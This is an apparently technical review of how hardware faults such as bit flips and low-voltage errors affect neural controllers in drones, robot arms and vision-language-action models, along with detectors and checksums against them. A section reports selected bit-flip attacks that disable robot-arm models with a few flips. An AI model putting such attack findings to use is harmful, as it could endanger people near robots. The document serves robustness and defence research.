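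Wan and colleagues compared faults that last for one decision with faults that persist, using a simpler test called Grid World, in which a program moves from square to square towards a goal while avoiding traps. A fault in one decision had almost no effect on the success rate, because later moves could correct it. A fault in memory, which affected every decision, reduced the success rate much more. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Minecraft agent, where the controller tolerated errors better than the planner, which runs less often. Unlike the Grid World program, though, a drone keeps moving between decisions, so one wrong decision close to a wall may leave it no time to correct.

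In Grid World, memory bits stuck at 1 harmed a neural network much more than bits stuck at 0. When the faults were present during training, the network coped with up to 0.7 per cent of its bits stuck at 0, but training failed with 0.2 per cent stuck at 1. Part of the explanation is that most of the stored bits should be 0, so sticking them at 0 changes nothing. Wan and colleagues also blame the size of the errors, because a bit stuck at 1 can turn a small weight into a large one. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, because the weights contain about seven 0s for every 1, and so 0.2 per cent of bits stuck at 1 would have produced about twice as many wrong bits as 0.7 per cent stuck at 0.

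As in the 2021 study, the simulated drones in *FRL-FI* tolerated bit flips best when the number format had no more range than the weights needed.

Wan and colleagues based a check on this sensitivity to large errors. After training, they recorded the smallest and largest weight in each layer and widened those limits by 10 per cent. During flight, the program skips any calculation that uses a weight outside the limits, so that weight acts like a missing connection. The check increased the distance flown under faults by 39 per cent and added less than 3 per cent to the running time.

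The check ignores the fractional part of each number to save hardware. If a layer's weights all lie between -0.5 and 0.5, the check detects a bit flip that changes 0.012 to -15.99 but misses one that changes it to 0.512. It also misses any wrong weight that stays within the layer's normal range.

### One bit flip in a whole flight program

*MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) tested a conventional flight program that builds a three-dimensional map from a depth camera, plans a route and steers the drone along it. The drone and its surroundings were simulated, but the program ran on a real computer. In each faulty flight, the researchers flipped one bit once in the result of an instruction. They assumed error-correcting memory protected stored data.

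| Surroundings | Success without a fault | Success with one bit flip | With the Gaussian detector | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100.0% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Few obstacles | 95.0% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Many obstacles | 85.0% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 84.7% |

The fault-free rates come from 100 flights each, so a rate of 85 per cent could easily be three or four points off. But the success rate fell in all four places, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. The gap between the two detectors is at most 1.7 points and could be due to chance.

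Even successful flights took longer when a fault occurred. The slowest took 63 to 93 per cent longer than the slowest flight without a fault, depending on the surroundings. A corrupted point on the route could send the drone towards an obstacle, where it had to stop, plan again and sometimes fly back. Such a detour could drain a small battery before the drone finished its mission.

Faults in mapping did the least harm, because if a flip marks an occupied block of the map as free, the blocks around it still show the obstacle. Errors in planning and control did more, as Jha and colleagues had found in driving software. But their random flips caused no hazards in simulated cars, whereas MAVFI's flips prevented some missions from finishing. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a drone can fail its mission without coming close to an obstacle. A wrong route may also stay in use until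 the drone plans again, unlike a car's throttle command, which lasts only a moment.

Both detectors monitor the values that pass between parts of the program, such as the drone's planned position and its estimated time to collision. They read only the sign and exponent bits of each value, treat them as an integer and calculate how much that integer has changed since the last reading. If a speed rises from 2 to 4 metres per second, the integer changes by 1, whereas flipping the exponent bit worth 64 changes it by 64.

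The Gaussian detector keeps a running mean and standard deviation of these changes for each value. It raises an alarm when a change is too many standard deviations from the mean, and the program then repeats the affected stage. The detector can miss a wrong value if the change is within the normal range.

The autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses all the changes into three numbers and then reconstructs the changes from those numbers. Hsiao and colleagues trained it on flights without faults, so it reconstructs normal combinations well and unusual ones badly. A large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. The autoencoder can therefore detect that a speed doesn't fit the planned route, even if neither is unusual by itself.

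When the autoencoder raises an alarm, the program repeats only the control stage, which takes 0.46 milliseconds. When the Gaussian detector raises one, the program may have to repeat the map update, which takes about 289 milliseconds, long enough for a drone flying at 5 metres a second to cover about 1.4 metres. The autoencoder added at most 0.0062 per cent to the computing time, compared with 2.22 per cent for the Gaussian detector.

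These detectors would be harder to use with a neural controller that turns images directly into commands, because it may not produce a separate map or route to check. Recalculating works only when the fault has gone. If a stored weight is still wrong, a second pass gives the same wrong answer.

For faults that do stop the program, *MAVFI* relies on the operating software to restart the part that crashed. *VAP* (2024), a study of how to protect autonomous machines, also treats restarting as the remedy for crashes and regards silent errors as potentially more serious. However, a drone flying at 5 metres a second travels 5 metres for every second the restart takes.

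### Training a drone to fly with wrong bits

Low voltage saves energy but makes memory cells fail. Wan and colleagues designed BERRY, published in 2023, to train a drone's network to work despite these failures. They tested it in simulation, using error patterns measured on real chips. At a given voltage, the same cells fail repeatedly, and one word of memory may contain several of them, so standard error-correcting memory may not correct the errors.

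Each training step in BERRY runs the network twice, once with the correct weights and once with a copy in which random bits have been flipped. The program calculates how to change the weights to improve each result, then uses both calculations to update the correct weights. The network gradually learns weights that work with or without flipped bits.

With no wrong bits, the ordinary network completed 88.4 per cent of its missions and BERRY's completed 88.8 per cent. With 0.1 per cent of bits wrong, the ordinary network's rate fell to 69.2 per cent and BERRY's to 84.4 per cent. With 1 per cent wrong, the rates fell to 33 and 74.8 per cent. BERRY's network also worked on a chip whose failed cells lay in columns, although it had trained on randomly scattered errors. It stored its weights in 8 bits, so these results don't show that the method would cope with the enormous numbers a flipped exponent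 bit can produce.

Computing uses about 6.5 per cent of the Crazyflie's power and the rotors use nearly all the rest, so lowering the chip's voltage saves energy mostly by letting the drone fly faster. A lower voltage produces less heat, so the chip needs a smaller heatsink. When the voltage fell from 1.28 to 0.79 times the lowest error-free voltage, the heatsink shrank from 3.26 to 1.22 grams. The lighter drone could accelerate harder to avoid obstacles, which raised its safe speed from 4.91 to 5.43 metres a second and shortened each flight.

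The table shows BERRY's results at several voltages, each given as a share of the lowest error-free voltage. The number of wrong bits is estimated from the network's size of 1.1 megabytes, or about 8.8 million bits.

| Voltage | Wrong bits | Success rate | Flight energy per mission | Successful missions per charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt (normal) | 0 | 88.4% | 53.19 J | 55.4 |
| 86% | fewer than 1 | 88.0% | 47.23 J | 62.1 |
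| 77% | about 2,200 | 88.4% | 44.88 J | 65.6 |
| 74% | about 18,000 | 83.4% | 49.14 J | 56.5 |
| 68% | about 510,000 | 63.2% | 61.96 J | 34.0 |

In Wan and colleagues' main result, at 77 per cent of the error-free voltage, the drone used 15.62 per cent less energy and completed 18.51 per cent more missions than at 1 volt. But most of this gain had been achieved by 86 per cent, where the network would usually have no wrong bits. Training the network to tolerate errors allowed a lower voltage, which reduced flight energy by about another 5 per cent. Below about 74 per cent, the drone took so many detours that it completed fewer missions than at the normal voltage.

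Each mission was a flight of about 15 metres that lasted under seven seconds. The researchers calculated the number of successful missions by multiplying the success rate by the number of flights the battery could power. This assumes that the drone can fly again after a failure, but a real drone that hit a wall might not be able to.

None of these three studies flew a real drone. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) reports tests on real microcontrollers, but these were deliberate attacks on a conventional autopilot. *RAYA* (2026) reports real Crazyflie flights in which the controller adjusted itself 20 times a second. It completed all five flights with a weakened motor and all five with unfamiliar aerodynamics, although the drone touched the floor during one of the motor tests. The three controllers it was compared with completed no flights under either condition. The faults were outside the controller,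 and the numbers it adjusted set how closely the drone tracked its path, so these flights provide little evidence about damaged network weights.

### When learning itself does harm

A drone may need to keep learning after its release because real surroundings differ from the simulator where it trained. In reinforcement learning, the drone tries an action, receives a reward that depends on the result, and changes its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In the 2021 drone study, only the last two layers kept learning this way.

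An update can do harm by changing the controller too much. Suppose a drone is 0.1 metres to the right of its path, and at each step its controller moves it towards the path by 0.5 × w times its distance from the path. Raising w from 1 to 2 is an improvement, because the drone then returns exactly to its path in one step instead of halving the distance. But if learning continues to raise w until it reaches 5, the drone moves 0.25 metres and ends up 0.15 metres to the left of the path. The next correction leaves it 0.225 metres to the right, and the swings keep growing.

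An update can also help in one situation and harm in another, because the network uses the same weights for both. For example, an update that makes a drone turn earlier in a wide hall might make it turn too early in a narrow corridor. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new learning erases much of what a network had learned before.

Hardware faults can make these problems worse. In Grid World, Wan and colleagues flipped bits during training and found that the network usually recovered if enough training remained. Faults late in training did more harm, and the simulated drone showed the same trend. But the reward fell sharply right after the flips and took several practice runs to recover, and a drone in the air would have to survive that period.

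Bits stuck at 1 could prevent the network from learning the task at all. Extra training did not help much once too many bits were stuck, because the program rarely tried new actions late in training.

Wan and colleagues therefore increased this experimentation whenever the reward dropped by more than 25 per cent within 50 practice runs. With this change, almost all temporary faults in the first 800 of 1,000 runs eventually became harmless. The method is much less suitable for a drone carrying a parcel past a building, because it needs many runs to detect the fault and then makes the drone try actions other than the one it currently rates highest.

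BERRY can also learn on the faulty chip itself, so that the network adapts to that chip's particular failed cells. In a simulation of the DJI Tello, another small drone, 6,000 steps of this extra learning raised the success rate from 63.8 to 84.8 per cent at 70 per cent of the error-free voltage. The learning used 2,711 joules and saved about 40 joules per mission compared with normal voltage. The drone would need nearly 70 missions to recover that energy, more than it completes on one charge, even without counting the energy it uses to fly while learning.

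### Drones that learn together

*FRL-FI* describes a system in which four simulated drones learned in different places and regularly sent their weights to a server. The server blended the weights and sent an updated set to each drone. This method, called federated learning, shares what each drone has learned without sharing its camera images.

Blending reduces one drone's error but also spreads it to the others. Suppose a weight should be 0.1 on all four drones, and a fault changes it to 8.1 on one of them. If the server averages the four values equally, the result is 2.1. The faulty drone's weight is now much closer to the correct value, but the other three drones have a wrong weight too.

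In the simulations, groups of drones that learned together flew further under faults than a single drone learning alone, and larger groups tolerated faults better. Faults at the server did more harm than faults on one drone, because the server sends its errors to every drone. When the drones contacted the server less often, server faults did less damage, but a faulty drone got help from the others less often.

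The server also kept a backup of its weights and updated it after every five exchanges. If a drone's reward fell by more than 25 per cent and stayed low for 200 practice runs, the server sent that drone the backup. If more than half the drones did badly, the server restored its own weights from the backup. With this protection, the drones flew an average of more than 712 metres before a collision.

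If the drones exchange weights after every run, the server would replace its backup about 40 times during those 200 runs. It would need to keep an older copy, or stop updating the backup when the reward first drops, to avoid saving the faulty weights. Even then, the method protects the final result of training much better than it protects the flights before the alarm.

### Updating only one layer

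*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh, 2025) describes a system that limits learning to one layer of a six-layer neural network. The network works alongside a conventional controller and adds corrections when a motor weakens. Before using the system, the researchers made small random changes to one layer at a time in simulation and measured how far the machine strayed from its intended motion. They chose the fourth layer because changing it gave the best average result.

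During operation, the program updates only that layer. One part of each update uses the current tracking error to change the weights in the direction that should reduce it. The other part pulls every weight towards zero so that the weights don't keep growing. The remaining layers stay as they were when engineers tested them, although they now feed into a changed layer or receive its output.

Taheri and colleagues proved that the tracking error stays within a limit if the disturbances are bounded and a suitable set of weights exists for the chosen layer. The limit could still be too large for a drone in a narrow corridor. The proof also covers weakened motors, but it doesn't guarantee that the layer could compensate for a stuck memory bit elsewhere in the network.

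The method was tested on a simulated spacecraft that turns by speeding up or slowing down four internal wheels. One wheel lost half its strength, and another lost three quarters. Updating the network's fourth layer gave a smaller error than updating its first or fifth, or leaving the network unchanged.

The conventional controller also received an estimate of how much strength each wheel had lost. This improved tracking for one wheel, where the estimated loss was 40 per cent and the true loss was 50. For the other wheel, the estimate was 45 per cent and the true loss was 75, and tracking was worse than with no estimate.

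### NASA's tests on an F-15

NASA had already tested learning during flight on a piloted aircraft, a modified F-15 fighter, in early 2006. Neural networks adjusted the commands for pitch, roll and yaw, and changed their weights up to 80 times a second when the aircraft's motion differed too much from the intended motion (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

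The engineers set the networks to ignore errors smaller than 120 per cent of those seen during fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, and put fixed limits on the weights. The networks ran on a single research processor, but the safety monitors were in a separate flight-control system with four redundant channels.

The flight computer created a fault by holding the left stabilator still. The stabilators are the movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one fixed, pulling the stick back produced only half the expected pitching force and also made the aircraft roll.

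Learning generally improved the pitch response, but pilots experienced a tendency towards side-to-side oscillation. In slides about the project, Bosworth reported that the weights had moved in the correct direction and that turbulence and sensor noise had not disrupted the learning. He linked the oscillation to the pilot and the network adapting at the same time. For example, a pilot may learn to push the stick left to cancel an unwanted roll to the right. If the network then removes part of that roll, the pilot's usual correction becomes too strong.

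In another set of flights, the engineers made the F-15 less stable by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the oncoming air. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reported that learning increased the stability margin and made the aircraft follow the intended motion more closely. However, the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, and Bosworth concluded that the system needed improvement. The networks reduced the error in following the intended motion but had no direct way to increase the stability margin, so they could stop adapting once that error was small enough, even if more stability was possible.

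## Robot arms and robots that follow instructions

Many researchers now control robot arms with networks far larger than the drone network that Wan and colleagues damaged in 2021, which chose among 25 actions. These larger networks also take instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the block in the bowl". Engineers call them vision-language-action models, or VLAs, because they turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. OpenVLA, a widely used example, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 75,000 times as many as the network that moved the PR2's arm in 2015.

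### From an instruction to a movement

A VLA passes the image and the instruction through a stack of transformer blocks. Its last part, the action head, turns the result into commands. Designers build the action head in three main ways.

A direct-regression head works like the last layer of the PR2's network and outputs the commands in a single pass.

A discrete-token head divides the range of each command into bins (256 in OpenVLA) and picks the bin with the highest score, much as a language model picks the next word. If the range runs from -1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide. A small error in the scores has no effect if the same bin still scores highest. If another bin overtakes it, the command may shift by as little as 0.008 or jump to the other end of the range.

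A flow-matching head starts with random numbers and turns them into commands over several steps, ten in the model π0. At each of π0's steps, the network calculates a change for each number, and the program applies a tenth of it. If a number starts at 1.0 and should end at 0.2, the calculated change is −0.8, and each step lowers the number by 0.08. A transient fault that adds 0.5 to the calculated change in one step shifts the number by 0.05, and later steps may undo part of the shift. An error in a stored weight can disturb all ten steps.

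Large networks are slow, so a VLA often outputs a group of commands at once, called an action chunk. OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA with a direct-regression head, outputs eight commands per chunk. If the arm carries out 20 commands a second and finishes each chunk before using a new image, it moves for 0.4 seconds without correction. A transient fault in one pass through the network can then corrupt eight commands in a row.

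How far the error grows after that depends partly on whether the commands are relative moves or target positions. If each command is a relative move, such as "2 millimetres to the left", and a wrong weight adds 1 millimetre every time, the hand is 20 centimetres off after 200 commands, unless the network uses the images to correct the drift. If each command is a target position, the same 1-millimetre error leaves the hand 1 millimetre off, however many commands follow.

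*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests VLAs on imperfectly set-up robots, reports results that fit this reasoning. A model that outputs target positions succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time with calibration faults and 97.6 per cent without. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the arm's reported position was nonsense, which suggests that it locates the arm from camera images. Yet when the arm's actual movements were off by 2 centimetres, its success fell from 96 to 47 per cent. So a network that can probably see its own mistakes does not always correct them. These faults were outside the network, and a damaged network might correct even less.

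Contact can turn a position error into a force. If a robot arm aims its hand 10 centimetres too low in free air, the hand just ends up in the wrong place. If a table stops the hand 10 centimetres above its target, and the arm pushes with 2 newtons for every millimetre it is short, the arm presses on the table with 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram load. Contact also changes the scene. If a block tips over, the arm may face a situation missing from its training, the problem that Ross and colleagues had with their drone.

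### Random and selected faults in stored weights

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (August 2026) measured the effects of bit flips on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Three selected flips in OpenVLA, a discrete-token model whose weights were stored as 8-bit integers, made the arm fail all 50 attempts. The arm succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts without faults and 80 per cent with 300 random flips. That drop was probably chance, because five different sets of random flips gave an average success rate of 90 per cent.

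| Model and task group | Action head | Success without faults | Selected flips that reduced success to zero | Success with 300 random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Discrete tokens | 88.0% | 3 | 80.0% |
| OpenVLA, Object | Discrete tokens | 80.0% | 5 | Not reported |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Discrete tokens | 83.3% | 2 | Not reported |
| OpenVLA, Long | Discrete tokens | 50.0% | 1 | Not reported |
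| π0, Spatial | Flow matching | 70.0% | About 100 | About the same as without faults |
| π0.5, Spatial | Flow matching | 93.3% | 300 | 96.7% |

The longest tasks failed after a single bit flip, as expected if errors build up with every step. OpenVLA-OFT also failed after one selected bit flip in its action head.

The random flips were few for such large networks. OpenVLA's weights take up about 55 billion bits, so 300 flips corrupt one bit in 185 million. This is a reasonable test of scattered particle strikes but a poor guide to memory at low voltage, where Wan and colleagues' drone network had one wrong bit in a thousand. The claim that random flips are harmless also rests on small samples. On another group of tasks, π0 succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts without faults and 21 of 30 with 100 random flips. That difference could be due to chance or to a real loss in performance.

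It is unclear why the flow-matching models withstood more selected flips. Their steps may dampen errors. When the researchers changed the random starting numbers, only 4 to 38 per cent of the change remained in the final commands, which is consistent with this explanation, but they caution that it is not proof. Each flip changed the output more in π0.5 than in π0, yet it took more flips to stop the arm from succeeding. The figure of 100 flips for π0 depends on the search used to select them. A different search needed about 1,000, and a better one might need fewer than 100.

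The study assumes that the memory has no effective error correction, which might otherwise repair OpenVLA's three flips. The researchers also changed the weights in software, so they measured the effects of wrong weights, not how likely hardware is to produce them.

They repeated the test on a real six-jointed arm that had to put a block in a bowl. Its controller was a version of π0.5 trained on real robots, with weights altered to imitate 100 bit flips. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without faults, 16 of 20 with random faults and none of 20 with selected faults. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent without faults and as high as 17 per cent with selected faults, but the selected faults are still clearly worse. The random faults were scattered across the whole network, while the selected ones were nearly all in one layer. A hardware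 defect that damages neighbouring weights could therefore do more harm than the random test suggests.

Protecting a small part of the network helped one of the models without flow matching. When 3.1 per cent of its weights, all in one early layer, were kept free of faults, it still succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts after 100 selected flips, compared with 90 per cent when intact. Protecting a random 3 per cent hardly helped, and success fell to 10 per cent after only three flips. The same approach failed on π0, even with 14 per cent of its movement-generating part protected. The researchers excluded the protected weights from the faults, so these results assume that the protection never fails.

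### Planner and controller at low voltage

Low voltage can cause errors in a network's arithmetic even when its stored weights are correct. Xie and colleagues simulated such errors for *CREATE*, and their main test system was JARVIS-1, an agent that plays Minecraft rather than controlling a robot.

JARVIS-1 has two networks. The planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, splits a task such as obtaining an iron sword into 5 to 20 subtasks. The controller, with 61 million parameters, chooses each action based on the state of the game, and a subtask often takes hundreds of actions. If a subtask is unfinished after 600 steps, the planner runs again. If the task is unfinished after 12,000 steps, it counts as failed. Xie and colleagues ran each test at least 100 times with simulated errors.

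The planner's success rate fell sharply when about two bits in 100 million were wrong. The controller's success rate didn't fall sharply until about one bit in 10,000 was wrong, an error rate about 5,000 times higher.

The planner is more fragile partly because it runs less often than the controller. One bad plan can send the agent after the wrong goal for hundreds of steps, whereas the controller can correct a bad action at the next step, and several actions may be acceptable. The planner also has the unusually large activations that allow one error to distort normalisation. Its parts that feed directly into normalisation were much more fragile than the others, while the controller's parts differed little. Finally, the planner does about 50 times as much arithmetic per run, so the same error rate produces more errors in a plan than in a single action.

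The controller's tolerance for errors depended on the task and on when the errors occurred. When more than one bit in 10,000 was wrong, it abruptly became worse at chopping wood and mining stone, which need a fixed sequence of actions. Its performance declined more gradually on tasks involving animals, whose movements are unpredictable even without faults. Errors while the agent was looking for a tree mostly caused detours, but errors while it was chopping could stop it from finishing. A robot arm might likewise tolerate more errors while reaching towards a cup than while closing its fingers around it.

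Xie and colleagues group VLAs with planners because they consider the two functionally similar. OpenVLA is also built on a large language model, so it may have the same problem with large activations. But a VLA that steers an arm runs repeatedly, so it can replace a wrong command much sooner than JARVIS-1 can replace a bad plan. The error rates at which JARVIS-1 failed in Minecraft are therefore a poor guide to when a VLA would fail.

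### Three remedies and the energy they save

The first remedy is a check in the chip that replaces any result larger than a layer normally produces with zero. Most correct results are close to zero, so this usually leaves a smaller error than replacing the wrong value with the largest normal one. When one bit in 100,000 was wrong, the check raised the planner's success rate on two basic tasks from zero to 85 and 83 per cent. The added circuits took up 0.08 per cent of the chip's area.

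The check still misses errors within the normal range, and the planner's large activations make that range wide. The second remedy narrows the range by mixing each list of activations with a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, called a Hadamard rotation. For example, it turns the list 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. The sum of the squares is still 64, so a common form of normalisation divides by the same number as before. The largest value has halved, so the check can now catch an error of 6 that would previously have looked normal. Engineers build the rotation into the weights in advance and reverse it in the weights of the next layer, so the network's output stays the same and no extra computation is needed during operation. With both remedies, the agent completed one of the tasks 85.6 per cent of the time when one bit in 100 was wrong, compared with 90.4 per cent when one bit in a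 million was wrong.

The third remedy changes the controller's voltage as the agent works. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its preference over the possible actions:

H = -Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the preference that action i receives. With four equally good actions, the entropy H is 1.39. If one action has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, H is about 0.17. Xie and colleagues found that low entropy marked the critical moments, such as chopping, when only one action would work. A small extra network, which always runs at normal voltage, predicts the entropy from the image and the subtask. Every five steps, the chip raises the voltage if the predicted entropy is low and reduces it if the predicted entropy is high. Adjusting the voltage only every 10 or 20 steps was too slow and lowered the success rate.

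This rule could be risky on a robot that works near people. High entropy may mean many actions are equally good, but it may also mean the network has not identified a good action, perhaps because a person has stepped into the robot's path. The chip would then lower the voltage when an error could hurt someone.

At 0.75 volts, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded. The size check restored 71 per cent of its error-free success rate on average, and adding the rotation raised this to 97 per cent. Across eight Minecraft tasks, the three remedies together cut the energy used for computing by 40.6 per cent compared with normal voltage, without lowering the success rate. Running every calculation twice was also reliable, but it at least doubled the energy. Memory uses energy too, so the saving for the whole chip was smaller, between 29.5 and 37.3 per cent across the models tested.

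Xie and colleagues estimate that a robot's battery would last 15 to 30 per cent longer, assuming that its computer uses about as much energy as its motors, or more. The Crazyflie drone uses only about 6.5 per cent of its power for computing, so the same saving in computing energy would directly cut its total consumption by less than 3 per cent.

Xie and colleagues also tried the remedies on models built for robots, again with simulated errors. The size check and the rotation reduced computing energy by an average of 50.7 per cent in OpenVLA and RoboFlamingo, another VLA. In two smaller controllers, Octo and RT-1, the size check and the adjustable voltage saved 39.3 per cent. Success rates stayed steady in both cases. But each model did only three tasks, and they tested planners and controllers separately because few open systems combine them. For these models they mainly report energy savings,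 which do not show how quickly an unprotected robot would fail as errors increased.

### What task success leaves out

When runs are scored only by success rate, an arm that stops short of the bowl counts as the same failure as one that slams a block into the table. A run also counts as a success if the arm completes the task but knocks over a glass on the way.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, ran 24 undamaged VLAs on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks and checked what happened during each run against limits. These included a contact force of 200 newtons, a tilt of 15 degrees for a carried object, a slip of 2 centimetres in the grip and a movement of 5 millimetres for any object the arm was not meant to move. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90 per cent of the tabletop runs, but 18 to 28 per cent of their runs broke at least one limit. In the kitchen, 38 to 56 per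 cent of successful runs broke at least one.

Some of these violations are trivial, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres. But in 7.1 per cent of tabletop runs, the arm completed its task and either reached at least twice a limit or hit itself. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

Failed runs broke a limit 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for successful runs. This suggests that a fault that makes an arm fail will often make it more dangerous too. However, these failures had causes other than faults, and a damaged network might leave the arm standing still. In a typical tabletop run that broke a force limit, the force stayed above the limit for only one control step, so even a transient fault might last long enough to cause a harmful impact.

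Dropping a load is another harm that a success rate does not measure. In one test in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, three selected bit flips reversed the gripper's open-or-close command in 99 per cent of steps but hardly changed the arm's movement. The test used recorded scenes, so no objects fell. An arm with this fault could carry a heavy part along its usual path and drop it on someone's foot.

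There is less evidence on harm to people. Fan and colleagues took their force limit from a standard for robots that work beside people, but their scenes contained no people. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adds a simulated stand-in for a person, which the arm has to work around. In *RedVLA* (2026), real arms that normally succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time picked up a knife when researchers laid one on the target object. Collisions are common even without a fault. On a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, π0.5 avoided collisions in only 23.1 per cent of cases. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) raised this to 91.2 per cent with a safety filter outside the network.

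*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) found that hardware faults in the computer running a vision-language-action model (VLA) could make a real arm move abruptly. The effect was momentary if the fault was transient, but lasted until shutdown if the fault had corrupted the stored weights. The study did not measure the force on a person, and no published study appears to have measured contact forces or dropped loads while a VLA with an internal fault controlled an arm. Fan and colleagues' method could help fill this gap in simulation, because it scores recordings of existing tasks and researchers could apply the same limits to runs with flipped bits.

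## Detecting an internal fault in time

An alarm is useful only if the machine can still avoid the hazard. The time between the fault and the hazard has to be long enough to detect the fault, choose a response and carry it out.

### The time budget

Suppose a steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 2 m/s², and the car can correct by accelerating back at the same rate. After t seconds the car has moved t² metres sideways and is drifting at 2t metres a second. Stopping the drift takes another t² metres. To stay within DriveFI's limit of 0.80 metres, 2t² can be at most 0.80, so the correction has to begin within 0.63 seconds. If choosing a response takes 0.1 seconds and the steering needs 0.2 seconds to react, the detector has 0.33 seconds to detect the fault, or ten decisions at 30 a second.

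The time available to detect a fault can shrink suddenly. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres a second when another driver changes lanes in front of it, cutting its safety margin from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then causes an unwanted acceleration of 2 m/s², the 2-metre margin lasts less than 0.2 seconds, whereas the 20-metre margin would have lasted about 1.5 seconds. An alarm after the wrong command has reached the throttle would come too late, so a check would help only if it finished before the command left the computer.

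### Range checks

The simplest such check is a range check like the one Wan and colleagues used on the weights of a drone's neural network. Engineers can also check activations, after recording each layer's normal range while the undamaged network processes many ordinary images. Ranger, an earlier method mentioned in *RangeGuard* (2026), keeps activations within the recorded ranges, which suppresses the enormous values that a flipped exponent bit can cause. The comparison happens before the next layer uses the value, so it causes almost no delay. It also needs few extra resources, as Xie and colleagues found with their simulated chip.

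A range check on stored weights detects very few bit flips if the weights are 8-bit integers. Intact weights can lie anywhere from -127 to 127, and the only other 8-bit value is -128, so almost any flip produces a weight that looks normal. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, three selected flips still changed OpenVLA-OFT's commands by an average of 0.83, slightly more than the commands' normal size of 0.80. A check on activations might detect some of these faults, but only when the wrong weight pushes a sum beyond its usual limits.

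In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) monitored the whole spread of activations instead of only the extremes. Their program adds up the activations in each map of a layer, then records the smallest sum, the largest and nine in between. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons, uses these numbers to detect whether something is wrong. They tested the method on five image networks, three of which they also trained on driving images.

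The monitoring method detected at least 98 per cent of the faults that changed a network's answer, and at least 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. In one network, monitoring only 2 of the 75 convolutional layers worked nearly as well. The method added as little as 0.3 per cent to the computing time.

A much smaller share of alarms would be correct on the road than in these tests, where faulty data outnumbered fault-free data by about two to one. Almost every frame on a real drive is fault-free. If 0.2 per cent of those frames set off the alarm, a camera taking 30 frames a second would cause a false alarm about every 17 seconds. Many of the test faults were also in the three highest exponent bits, where errors are largest and easiest to detect.

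### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A car may already have a monitor that warns when the camera image differs from the training images, for example because of fog. If the monitor examines only the image, it cannot detect a wrong weight, because the error appears only once the network starts processing the image.

A monitor inside the network can also miss the fault. Geissler and colleagues found that noisy or blurred images typically change many activations slightly, whereas a memory fault typically changes a few activations enormously. A monitor designed for one pattern may not detect the other. The researchers' detector could distinguish the two, but they had trained it on examples of both.

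Some monitors rely on the network's confidence, which a fault can distort. For example, a wrong weight in the last layer could raise the score of one answer for nearly every image, so the network would give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Checksums on stored weights

A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer list. For the weights 3, -7, 12 and 5, a simple checksum is their sum, 13. If a bit flip turns the 3 into -125, the sum becomes -115 and no longer matches the stored checksum. A flip that turns the 3 into 2 also changes the sum, so the method detects small errors that a range check would miss. A plain sum can miss two errors that cancel, such as 3 becoming 2 while 12 becomes 13. Practical checksums combine the numbers in ways that make this much less likely.

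Correct weights stay the same after training, so an unusual scene can't cause a false alarm when the program checks them against a checksum. Only a fault in the checksum or in the circuit that calculates it can. But the check doesn't detect arithmetic errors, and if it covers only main memory, it misses a wrong copy of a weight in an on-chip buffer. If the controller keeps learning, the program has to recalculate the checksum after every update, so a harmful update passes the check.

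The delay in detecting a wrong weight depends on the size of the network. OpenVLA's weights take up about 7 gigabytes as 8-bit integers. A computer that reads 200 gigabytes a second would need 35 milliseconds to check them all, and the network also has to read from the same memory while it runs. If the network made 2.5 passes a second and the program checked one hundredth of the weights after each pass, a wrong weight could remain in use for 40 seconds. A designer could have the program check the most sensitive layers after every pass and the others less often, but would need to know which layers are most sensitive.

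### Checksums on matrix products

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second and adding the results. For example, multiplying a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A fault that flipped the bit worth 16 in the 43 would turn it into 59.

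*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes how to predict the sum of all the entries in a matrix product without calculating the product. For example, if the columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6, and the rows of the second add up to 11 and 15, the predicted sum is 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134. If the entries in the calculated product add up to 150, the sum is off by 16, so the product contains an error.

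*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains how to find and correct the wrong entry. For each row, the program predicts a plain sum and a weighted sum that counts the second entry twice.

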